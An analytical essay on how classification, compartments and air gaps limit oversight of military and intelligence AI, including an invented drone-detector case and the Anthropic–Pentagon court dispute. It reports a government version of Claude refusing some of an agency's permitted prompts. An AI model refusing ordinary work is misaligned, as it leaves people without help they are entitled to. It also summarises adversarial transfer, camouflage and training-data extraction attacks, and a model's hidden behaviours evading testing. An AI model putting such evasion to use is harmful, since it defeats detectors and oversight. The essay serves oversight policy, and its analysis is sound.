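# Secrecy and Oversight of AI in Defense and Intelligence

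## What do classification, compartments and air gaps hide, and from whom?

Defense and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to sort imagery, run cyber operations and advise military planners. Much of this software runs on classified networks, and the rules that keep secrets from foreign adversaries also restrict the people who check on the agencies. These overseers include inspectors, auditors, legislators, judges and testers. The rules can also shut out the company that built a model. These restrictions have become more important as the systems spread. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that eight companies had agreed to put their technology on the Department of Defense's classified networks.

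A system's legibility is how far an overseer can inspect it, follow its use and check claims about it. Classification, compartments and air gaps each reduce legibility. A classification marking restricts access to a piece of information, a compartment to a program or source, and an air gap to a network, so a person who gets past one can still be blocked by another.

### Markings, clearances and need to know

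Presidents have set most American secrecy rules by executive order, and Congress has added some by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009 and reproduced on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page, grades secrets by the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage. Information stays unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it.

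Classification rules also apply to the records an AI system produces. Officials may classify information about the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems", and a model's error rate plausibly counts as information about both. Anyone who extracts or summarizes classified material must carry its markings into the new document. An analyst who files a model's summary of Secret reports will therefore ordinarily mark the summary Secret, and a log of the prompts that quoted those reports will ordinarily be marked Secret too. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something sensitive. A spreadsheet of an AI tool's harmless-looking mistakes could be classified on this basis if an adversary could learn from the pattern how to fool the tool.

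The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. People who lawfully hold the information may challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders can request a declassification review, but they must first know that there is something to request. Otherwise they must wait for the classification to expire, by default after ten years, though officials can set a term of up to twenty-five, which is long compared with the time an AI model stays in use.

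A clearance is a finding that a person may be trusted with information at a given level. The process consists of a background investigation, a decision on the results, and then continuous vetting, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Top Secret access requires a higher tier of investigation than Secret. Just over 4 million people held a clearance at the end of fiscal 2016, according to *Tackling the Security Clearance Backlog* (Aftergood, 2018). Official figures on the clearance system deserve some caution, because GAO checked 305 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Much of what the government told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 also understated how long a clearance takes, which matters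 to an outside tester waiting for one.

So many people hold clearances that the lack of one seldom keeps someone from seeing a particular file. The 2009 order also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that the person's official duties require the information. Whoever holds the information decides whether the person asking has that need, according to a government briefing booklet posted by The Black Vault, an online document archive. This is sensible between colleagues but awkward for an overseer, because the office under review gets an early say in what the reviewer needs to see. Inspectors and auditors have legal rights of access that reduce the problem, but they too must know what to ask for.

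### Compartments and special access programs

Agencies can restrict access further within a single classification level. The *DoD Information Security Program* manual separates "collateral" information, which carries only a classification level, from sensitive compartmented information (SCI) and special access programs (SAPs). SCI mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, and SAPs protect particularly sensitive capabilities and operations. "Compartment" is the everyday word for both kinds of restriction, although the Department of Defense also uses it for one tier in its hierarchy of SAPs.

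The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) requires program managers to limit access to the minimum number of people necessary. A newcomer needs the clearance, a valid need to know and a satisfactory personnel check, and must be someone who "will contribute to program execution or oversight". Oversight is therefore a reason to grant access under the policy.

What a special access program hides, and from whom, depends on its type. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) distinguishes acknowledged programs, whose existence is public but whose details are secret, from unacknowledged ones, whose existence is also secret. The Secretary of Defense can waive the normal reporting to Congress for an unacknowledged program if it would harm national security. For programs without a waiver, members of the defense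 committees may see all programs in their committee's jurisdiction, and members of the intelligence committees may see those the department has designated as intelligence-related. One professional staff member from each party on each committee may have access to the full set. GAO staff can get access for specific projects.

Only a committee's chair, ranking minority member, staff directors and one security manager have access to a waived program, unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves more people. The Federation of American Scientists counted eight legislators on the defense committees who had this access under the earlier rules.

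Legislators' personal staff get no access to any special access program (SAP), so a senator who relies on her own technology adviser to understand machine learning must attend SAP briefings without him. Contractors may not give SAP material to members of Congress or their staff unless the director of the department's central SAP office approves.

### Air gaps and Impact Levels

An air gap physically or logically separates a network from the internet and from the supplier's own systems. For cloud services, the Department of Defense expresses the required degree of separation as an Impact Level. The Defense Information Systems Agency's security guide, *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), defines four levels. Level 2 is for public or low-sensitivity data, which users reach over the internet. Level 4 holds controlled unclassified information, such as data that supports military operations. Level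 5 holds the more sensitive part of that category and unclassified national security systems.

At Level 6, which takes information up to Secret, the provider must dedicate the whole infrastructure to government use and keep it separate from its other infrastructure. Users connect privately through SIPRNet, the department's Secret network, or through other approved circuits. DISA expects the result to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial product. The software may well be the same, but telemetry, the usage and performance data that a deployed system normally sends to its maintainer, has no open route back. Some of the supplier's staff may still work inside the separate environment. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a Secret cloud operated by cleared US citizens, though they may not include anyone who understands a particular model.

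The 2026 agreements also mention Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense calls "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". The public can read in some detail what Level 6 requires of a provider in DISA's guide, but the guide has no Level 7. An older Department of Defense edition of the guide refers missions above Secret to other departmental and intelligence-community policies.

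### Who does the checking, and with what

Inspectors general work inside the agencies and investigate waste, abuse and illegality. GAO audits from outside the executive branch. Congressional committees control money and can summon officials. Courts rule on the cases that reach them, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears the government's surveillance applications largely in secret. There are also review bodies such as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch that can see classified material. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees realistic trials of new systems, decides which secret acquisition programs need that oversight. A supplier has no formal duty to oversee its customer, but it usually knows the most about how its model fails.

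They all need some mix of interpretability, monitoring and incident reports. Interpretability is the ability to explain a model's output from its internal workings, and a judge or government lawyer who wants reasons for a decision will look for it first. Monitoring is a continuing record of what the system does and how often it is wrong. Incident reports describe particular failures and reach someone with the power to act on them. GAO's framework for auditing AI covers data, governance, performance and monitoring, and an auditor can do part of that audit without any theory of what happens inside the model.

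### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, coined the term "double black box" for the combination of government secrecy and opaque AI. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, an essay that previews her 2025 book, the outer box is national security decision-making, which outsiders cannot see. Officials classify what they do, Congress relies on those officials for information, and courts must wait for someone to bring a case and then tend to defer to the executive, as she argued again in a lecture reported in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026). The inner box is an AI system whose users cannot tell why it made a given recommendation, so even insiders who can see a decision cannot fully account for it.

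Even when targeting is secret, an inspector with the right clearance can ask an official why he chose one target over another and judge the answer. But if a model did part of the choosing, the official may truthfully answer that the system ranked that target first, leaving the inspector no obvious way to pursue the question.

In *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book published by the Miller Center, Deeks writes that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially one a contractor trained. They therefore cannot easily say whether an agency collected some of it without a required warrant. Engineers who decide which outcomes the system should favor also take over choices that lawyers and policymakers used to make. After a drone strike that kills civilians, observers may already be unable to tell whether the military or the CIA carried it out.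 AI makes blame even harder to place by involving a developer, a data supplier and an operator who trusted the software. Deeks calls this combination "double unaccountability".

Her evidence for this is largely analogy. She recalls that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how National Security Agency surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the surveillance court, and she predicts that neural networks will make such errors common. That seems likely, but the original mistake happened without a neural network, because the software was complicated and the lawyer describing it was too far removed from it. Part of what she attributes to the inner box is therefore an older lack of technical expertise, which training and better staffing might ease.

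Deeks's description of the inner box also needs to distinguish having access to a model's internals from understanding them. She writes that users and even programmers "generally cannot access the algorithms' internal processes", but someone with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activations, can read every number in it. That person usually lacks a reliable account of what the numbers mean. Secrecy rules control who can see the numbers, but a security clearance doesn't provide that account.

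The two black boxes, secrecy and the opacity of AI models, do most harm in combination, because each blocks the usual way of managing the other. People manage machines they cannot explain by testing them heavily and recording their failures, but classification restricts those tests and records. They have long managed secret human decisions by letting a few trusted outsiders question the decision-maker, and that questioning is less effective when the decision relies on an opaque model. Deeks proposes remedies, including a new statute on high-risk systems. Patel (2025), in a largely favorable review titled *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, points out a difficulty for any such scheme. Existing rules for notifying Congress are designed for discrete events such as a covert operation, whereas an AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously.

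### An invented case: flagging vehicles from the air

Just Security's essay mentions tools that search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity. Suppose one such tool runs on a Secret network and flags vehicles that look like missile launchers. The follow-up reports, which establish what each vehicle really was, are kept in a compartment because they draw on an informant.

In the first month, the drones film 10,050 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. The tool catches 45 of the launchers but also wrongly flags 100 trucks, 1 percent of the other 10,000 vehicles. Of the 145 flags the analyst receives, 45, or 31 percent, are right. The unit then moves to a farming district where people haul irrigation pipe under tarpaulins, and the false-alarm rate rises to 3 percent. With the same number of vehicles and launchers, the tool now raises 300 false alarms, and only 45 of its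 345 flags, or 13 percent, are right.

To the analyst, this looks like a busier month. To discover that the tool has got worse, someone with access to both the network and the compartment has to match the flags against the follow-up reports. The five launchers the tool missed are even harder to find, because it never flagged them and someone would have to watch the discarded video. An engineer with white-box access might work out that the model is reacting to long covered loads, but she would want the Secret footage to reproduce the error. If a strike destroys a farmer's truck, the report may record a misidentification by the analyst and omit the software, unless the form includes a question about it. The supplier, who could retrain the model, may never hear about the error.

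The table shows how the access rules apply to this case. Contracts and programs vary, so the entries are illustrative. "Prompts" here means the video and search settings that go into the tool.

| | Weights | Prompts | Outputs | Error rates | Outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator (the analyst) | No | Own work | Own work | Only if the program office shares them | Only with access to the compartment |
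| Program office | Depends on the contract | Yes, if the system keeps logs | Yes, if the system keeps logs | Test results; field rates only if someone matches flags to reports | Yes, if its staff are in the compartment |
| Supplier | Yes, except perhaps for versions tuned on secret data | Only through cleared staff on site | Only through cleared staff on site | Its own tests on unclassified data | Rarely |
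| Inspector general | On request, with experts to study them | On request | On request | Whatever the program office recorded | On request, with access to the compartment |
| Committee staff | Very unlikely | Examples in a briefing | Examples in a briefing | If the department reports them | Selected cases, for the few staff with access |
| Public | No | No | No | Only after release | Sometimes, from witnesses on the ground |

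The program office comes closest to a full row, and its work is what an overseer would be checking. Classification explains only some of the gaps. The analyst lacks the weights partly because a company treats them as its property, and nobody has a field error rate until someone does the matching. The public may well see an outcome, such as a burned-out truck, before Congress does, but with no sign that software played a part. A request to the supplier will not help, because the Freedom of Information Act does not reach contractors, as the Miller Center excerpt notes. Committees receive better briefings, but Patel, summarizing Deeks, writes that legislators may not learn that an intelligence report or a strike involved AI, and so may not know which incidents to investigate.

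## What would be lost if these systems were open to inspection?

The rules that prevent Congress from learning the error rate of a launcher-spotting tool also prevent the launchers' owners from learning it. Officials defended secrecy on such grounds long before AI. One of the fuller statements of their case is the *Overview* that opens the 1997 report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress created and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired. The *Overview* argues that military missions depend on surprise and that their success may depend on protecting key technologies, such as the spy plane Lockheed developed in secret in the 1950s. Informants can die when an agency fails to protect their names, and the loss of one may frighten off others. The case for secrecy is hard to assess because much of the best evidence for it is secret. The commission took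 its wartime examples from the Second World War because most of the recent successes were still classified.

Critics of secrecy accept much of the case for it. Deeks (2023), in *Who's Tackling Classified AI?*, grants that the government must often work in secret to protect its military advantage and keep its allies' trust. For AI, the worry is that an adversary could evade a detector, extract secrets from training data or prompts, steal the model, or gain access to its logs. Research on machine-learning security supports some of these fears more strongly than others.

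### Evading a detector

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which alterations work best. Without the weights, he can submit inputs and study the outputs. If he can't do that either, he can design the alteration against a substitute model of his own and hope that it also works on the real one. This is called a transfer attack. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes transfer attacks as the most realistic threat, because owners can keep weights secret and limit the number of queries.

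Researchers ran nine transfer attacks on image classifiers, using 18 models as substitutes and another 163 as targets. On a standard set of small images, ordinary models misclassified 6 percent of the unaltered pictures and, averaged over the attacks, 77 percent of the altered ones, so keeping their weights secret gave them very little protection. Models hardened against such attacks did far better, with error rates rising from 12 percent to 15 percent when the attacker's substitute was an ordinary model and to about 21 percent when it was a hardened one. The substitutes were trained on the same public images as the targets, an advantage that a military adversary might lack. Keeping a detector's training images secret may therefore protect it more than keeping its weights secret.

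Vehicle camouflage is closer to the military problem. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes patterns that researchers designed against two known detectors. When they tried the patterns on other detectors, a standard measure of detection accuracy fell by at least 47.1 percent. They also projected the patterns onto model vehicles and photographed them with a smartphone, and the detector's confidence clearly dropped. This tabletop demonstration fell far short of hiding a real launcher from a drone, but it did not require inside knowledge of the target detector.

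Inside knowledge could make evasion much easier. An enemy who learned that the hypothetical tool from the previous section wrongly flags long loads under tarpaulins could cover loads like these on fifty farm trucks and overwhelm the analyst with false alarms, without using any machine learning. That knowledge would come from detailed error reports, which are also what an overseer most needs.

### Training data and prompts

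Language models can memorize parts of their training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long, nearly word-for-word passages from commercial models and, in a few cases, whole books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorized heavily. A field report that appears once in a training set is probably harder to extract, though an adversary might need only a name from it.

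This risk depends on whether agencies train models on secrets or only let models read them. The Decoder, summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, says the Pentagon has discussed letting companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Previously, models could read such data but not learn from it. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), former CIA analysts explain the danger. One of them, Brian Raymond, imagines an assistant that has learned everything, and an Iraq analyst who asks it for the real names of agents in Asia. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," he says. Raymond now runs a company that sells part of the solution, so he has a financial interest in the problem, but his example is sound.

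The usual way to keep secrets out of a model's weights is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents in a restricted library and passes them to the model along with the question. The library holds only documents the analyst is cleared to read. An inspector could then examine the weights without seeing any intelligence reports, but inspecting the prompts would reveal both the retrieved text and what the agency wants to know.

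A model can reveal confidential information even if it never repeats its training text. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (2025) examines how recipients can infer confidential properties from a shared model, and argues that a defense built against one fixed attack fails once the attacker adapts. The paper concerns commercial models, but a military detector might similarly reveal that most of its training images came from one stretch of coast.

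### Stolen weights and raided logs

Someone who copies a model's weights gets its capability without paying to develop it. They can also search for the model's blind spots and try to extract its training data for as long as they like.

Researchers have also studied a slower form of theft, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers to a limited number of queries. *Model Privacy* (2025) offers a common framework for judging these attacks and the defenses against them, which earlier work often lacked. The framework is of little help in judging the risk on an air-gapped network, because outsiders cannot send queries to it. The danger there is that someone will copy the model file. That is a good reason to refuse outside testers a copy, but a weaker reason to stop them from working with the model on the agency's premises.

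The evidence on logs is even thinner. A full log of an intelligence assistant would hold the analysts' questions, the documents the software retrieved and its answers, so one break-in could expose many operations. German reports that secure systems often erase questions and answers when a session ends. Their builders evidently regard stored exchanges as a liability, but this doesn't show that anyone has broken into such a log. Erasing the exchanges also destroys a record that an inspector would need. An agency could keep each compartment's log inside that compartment, although a fault affecting several compartments would then be harder to spot.

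All of these harms depend on the information reaching an adversary, so they are a stronger argument against publication than against inspection by someone with a clearance. Inspection still carries some risk because people with clearances can pass secrets to an adversary, as the CIA officer Aldrich Ames did. The 1997 commission cites his case as proof that lost secrets can get people killed.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

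The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should be one that "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble" (translation given in Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*). The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." The design of a good cipher can be public because its security rests on a key, a short secret that its users can replace if it leaks.

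Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system makes an attacker's work harder, but they oppose relying on secrecy for protection. Hiding a system does not remove its flaws, and it reduces the outside scrutiny that might find them before an attacker does.

The principle fits learned models only partly. Engineers can usually separate an ordinary program from the private data it handles, but training data shapes a model's behavior and may be recoverable from it. Publishing the measures that a system optimizes can also encourage people to game them. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for this second problem, in which full disclosure makes a system less useful for its purpose. Replacing a model is also harder than changing a cipher key, which a clerk can do in minutes. A detector with a known blind spot needs retraining, and the new version may have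 the same blind spot.

Designers can sometimes restore a secret key by adding randomness. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tested a defense against attackers who spy on a machine-learning chip through its power consumption. The defense disturbed the attackers' data according to a fixed, public rule. One attacking model was right 45.5 percent of the time against the strongest version, and 56.5 percent after retraining on disturbed data. The paper concludes that a fixed public rule is mere obfuscation, and that a fresh secret pattern for each run would be more likely to resist attack.

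The transfer-attack study contains a similar lesson, although Fenaux and colleagues present it as evidence for obscurity. They modeled a game in which the defender chooses an ordinary or a hardened model and the attacker chooses an ordinary or a hardened substitute. Revealing the defender's choice helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. For one attack on a large image collection, the target's error rates were:

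| | Defender uses ordinary model | Defender uses hardened model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker uses ordinary substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Attacker uses hardened substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who openly uses the hardened model every time suffers an error rate of 36.41 percent, because the attacker picks the hardened substitute. Suppose that he instead chooses at random, using the ordinary model a fraction *q* of the time. The attacker's two options are equally good when

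58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*),

which gives *q* = 0.2153 and an error rate of 36.07 percent. The attacker gets that result whichever substitute he uses, even if he knows *q*. The defender could therefore publish the odds at no cost, provided that each individual choice stayed secret. In this game the choice works like a key, and the policy behind it can be public.

The measured loss from openness is small, partly because the attacker learns only whether the model is hardened. Publishing the weights or a list of blind spots would presumably cause a much larger loss.

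### How much secrecy is unnecessary?

Kerckhoffs wanted the secret part of a system to be small, but official reviews have repeatedly found that American agencies classify too much. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy concluded in 1997 that the system "neither protects nor releases national security information particularly well". It also said, in a passage quoted in Government Executive's *Panel* (1997), that federal secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret". Moynihan's *Chairman's Foreword* recalls that after Senator John Kerry's colleagues had reviewed thousands of classified documents about prisoners of war and missing servicemen, Kerry estimated that a couple of hundred pages at most still mattered.

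The commission argued that excess secrecy endangers real secrets because people stop respecting classification markings. It proposed a law that would make officials weigh the public benefit of disclosure and recertify anything they wanted to keep secret beyond ten years. Tom Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, testified in 2016 that most of the commission's recommendations were never carried out (Unredacted, *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, 2016).

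The count of new secrets fell afterwards. Agencies reported 258,633 original classification decisions in 2005 and 53,425 in 2015, though the Federation of American Scientists (2016) cautions that these were estimates. Price (2017), in *National Archives*, reports 39,240 original decisions in 2016 and more than 55 million derivative decisions, which carry existing markings into new documents. AI assistants that summarize classified files will probably increase the number of derivative decisions.

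The Information Security Oversight Office gives more recent figures in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Its inspectors examined nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify and found eight deficient. They also found errors in 34 percent of 161 classified documents, most often a missing list of sources. These errors are careless, but the documents could still contain information that would cause harm if disclosed.

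Appeals are more revealing. The interagency panel that hears them ruled on 33 documents that year, releasing 20 in full and 6 in part and keeping 7 secret. But people tend to appeal the cases they expect to win, and the files included papers on Laos from 1961 and on the 1991 Gulf War, which may have become safe to release simply because of their age. The panel decided 14 appeals and closed 44 on administrative grounds. At that pace, it would need about two decades to clear the roughly 1,200 still waiting, even if nobody filed another.

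The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) objects that interviews and an intelligence summary from the official inquiry into the September 11 attacks remain classified against the inquiry's wishes. None of these reviews singled out AI systems. They give some reason to doubt that an AI test report marked Secret needs to be secret, but they can't show how often such a marking is wrong.

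### Which facts do harm

In the launcher case, the alert threshold (the score above which the tool flags a vehicle) should stay secret, because an adversary with a similar model could adjust his camouflage until the vehicle scored just below it. The list of targets and the informant's reports should stay secret too.

The unit could probably disclose that it uses such a tool, describe the tests in general terms and publish the overall error rates. Knowing that 1 percent of ordinary vehicles set off a false alarm does little to help anyone hide a launcher. If a legislator also learns that only 31 percent of the flags were right, she can ask what analysts do before they act on a flag.

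The loss depends largely on how much detail is released. If the same false-alarm rate were broken down by district and cargo, an enemy could learn which trucks to cover. He could use a full list of test conditions to work out which conditions nobody had tested. An agency would have to report the results for an unacknowledged program only as part of a total for many systems.

Intelligence agencies already publish some totals of this kind. In April, ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates them, released annual statistics on the use of surveillance powers for the thirteenth year. The government also disclosed that it requested $81.9 billion for its national intelligence program for fiscal 2026. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Report 119-51* includes this figure and refers to a classified annex. Budget totals and counts of surveillance orders don't measure how well anything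 worked, so publishing error rates would go further than these disclosures.

Published error rates would make the agencies' AI principles more informative. Deeks gives the agencies credit for releasing principles on reliability, safety and accountability, but finds them too general to settle hard questions, such as how often an agency should tolerate a language model making things up. A published error rate would at least show how often an agency tolerates this now.

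Detailed error reports may need protection even after an agency retires a model. Camouflage that defeats one detector often works on others, and a tarpaulin that fooled the retired model could also fool a successor trained on the same images.

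## What can an AI company see once its model runs on a classified network?

An AI company can't see the prompts that officials type into its model on a classified network, or the answers they get, unless somebody arranges access. The company would need them to find faults that appear only in military work, or to check that a customer is keeping to the terms of use, but they are more sensitive than the model's weights and weaknesses. The company already has the weights and knows many of the weaknesses, so an agency protects little by hiding those from it.

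How much the company sees depends on who hosts the weights, who runs the safety stack (the classifiers, filters and monitoring around the model), who can read the prompts, and who can change or stop the model. A classifier is a program that scores a prompt or an answer for signs of misuse. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have described very different arrangements.

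| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host | An outside cloud provider | A cloud service, with no copies on devices in the field |
| Safety stack | A monitor scores prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores | OpenAI runs it and updates the classifiers |
| Prompts | Anthropic cannot see them | OpenAI's classifiers presumably process them; how much its cleared staff can read is unclear |
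| Changes | Anthropic trains a new version, which the cloud provider and the Department of Defense test before use | OpenAI controls the safety stack; who approves a new model is unclear |
| Stopping it | Anthropic cannot shut it down | OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it, and its safety stack could presumably block requests |

When Anthropic described its system, it was in court fighting a claim that it might sabotage military software, so it benefited from showing how little it could see or do. OpenAI was defending a new military contract and benefited from showing how much it could see and do. Anthropic's account has had the harder test, because its opponent in court was the customer and could have contradicted it.

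### Anthropic hands its model over

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. In March 2025 the Department of Defense started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's chief executive lists intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation among the uses of Claude in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

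In a sworn declaration in March 2026, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said the company has no access to the deployed copy of a model once it delivers the model to the outside company that runs the cloud, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*. Anthropic can't change that copy, he said, so even a small fix requires a new version, which replaces the old one only after the cloud provider and the department's security reviewers approve it. In its April brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic likewise said that after deployment it has no visibility, no technical means of control and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

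Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026) gives a fuller account. Commercial versions of Claude have safeguards that detect some harmful activity as it happens and can intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything. Anthropic is best placed to explain a high score, but it can't read the scores or the prompts. An inspector general could presumably ask for the records.

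Anthropic's terms of use for military customers permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that these limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not technically enforce them or directly see how the department used the model. A user could have broken them without the company's knowledge. Anthropic's remaining influence came from training, because a model that has learned to refuse certain requests may keep refusing them on any network.

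The department and the cloud providers test each new version with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier baselines and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. It responds to feedback and requests from the department, so it learns about a failure only if someone notices it and decides to tell the company.

That channel has worked at least once, though for an unclassified system. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic found out and worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. People complain about refusals because they interrupt work, but are much less likely to report a wrong answer they believed or a prohibited use that went smoothly. Anthropic told the court that its government customers had given it only positive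 feedback on Claude's performance. This suggests the customers were satisfied, but it can't rule out errors that nobody caught.

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic filed press reports in court that described it as having raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use. A company that can't read prompts has to learn about such a use from the contractor, the customer or the press, and would then have little evidence for judging whether the use fell within its terms.

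The other case is the war with Iran. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in its bombing campaign, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. That answer is believable given how Anthropic delivers its models. If Claude did contribute to the strike, Anthropic could not discover the error by itself or correct it in the next version.

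### The Pentagon's case against supplier control

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and declared it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company's products from sensitive military systems.

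The department mainly argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country fights, because they answer to the public for those decisions and the law already limits what they may do. In a post quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

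Dependence on a supplier also carries a practical danger, because a vendor that can withhold a critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to its use can disrupt an operation without intending sabotage. The America First Policy Institute, which published *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made this point in a brief supporting the government. For example, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. A commander under attack would be unlikely to have time for such a call.

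This is a good argument against letting a company approve operations one by one, but Anthropic denied wanting that power. According to the LessWrong post, its head of policy, Sarah Heck, swore that the company had offered contract language disclaiming any right to veto lawful operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction beyond its terms of use. Amodei had also defended those terms partly on technical grounds, writing to Michael that they reflected what Anthropic knew about how its models fail, and a supplier can warn about its product's limits without claiming control over operations.

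The argument is also weaker against a supplier that can see how its model performs but can't interfere. The department could send Anthropic the risk scores, or a monthly count of errors, without giving it any power over an operation. Still, a company that sees more will ask more questions. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations, but he identified no step that the company took to stop the use. Another supplier that learned of this would have a reason not to ask questions.

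### What the courts made of Anthropic's limited access

Hegseth's designation rested on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. In a declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future versions. The government later told the California court that real-time access was not its "true concern". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The government has therefore not rebutted Anthropic's account of what the company can reach after delivery.

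Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found no reasonable basis for suspecting sabotage and concluded that the government had punished the company for its public statements. She also faulted the department for not telling Congress which less drastic measures it had considered, as the law required. Hegseth had sent six identical letters to congressional committees without that explanation. Although the company was already at the center of a public dispute, the letters gave legislators little information with which to check the decision.

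On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered the point about the kill switch by arguing that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using systems "trapped in amber". The majority was therefore concerned with the influence that any AI company has over its own model before delivery. The department tests new versions before using them, but tests can miss a carefully hidden behavior. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That opacity is a reason both to be wary of the supplier and to want its help when the model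 behaves strangely.

The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, attributes this to how the majority read two words in the statute, which covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that this reading would cover a contractor that openly enforced the terms of its own license. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

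This reading could discourage suppliers from monitoring their models. A safety stack that blocks a request "denies" a function more directly than a contract term the company can't enforce. The department is unlikely to object to blocks it agrees with, but a company that blocked something the department wanted would face legal risk. That risk would be lower if the company's monitor only kept records, though the Maduro episode suggests that a company could still lose the department's trust by acting on them.

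The ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

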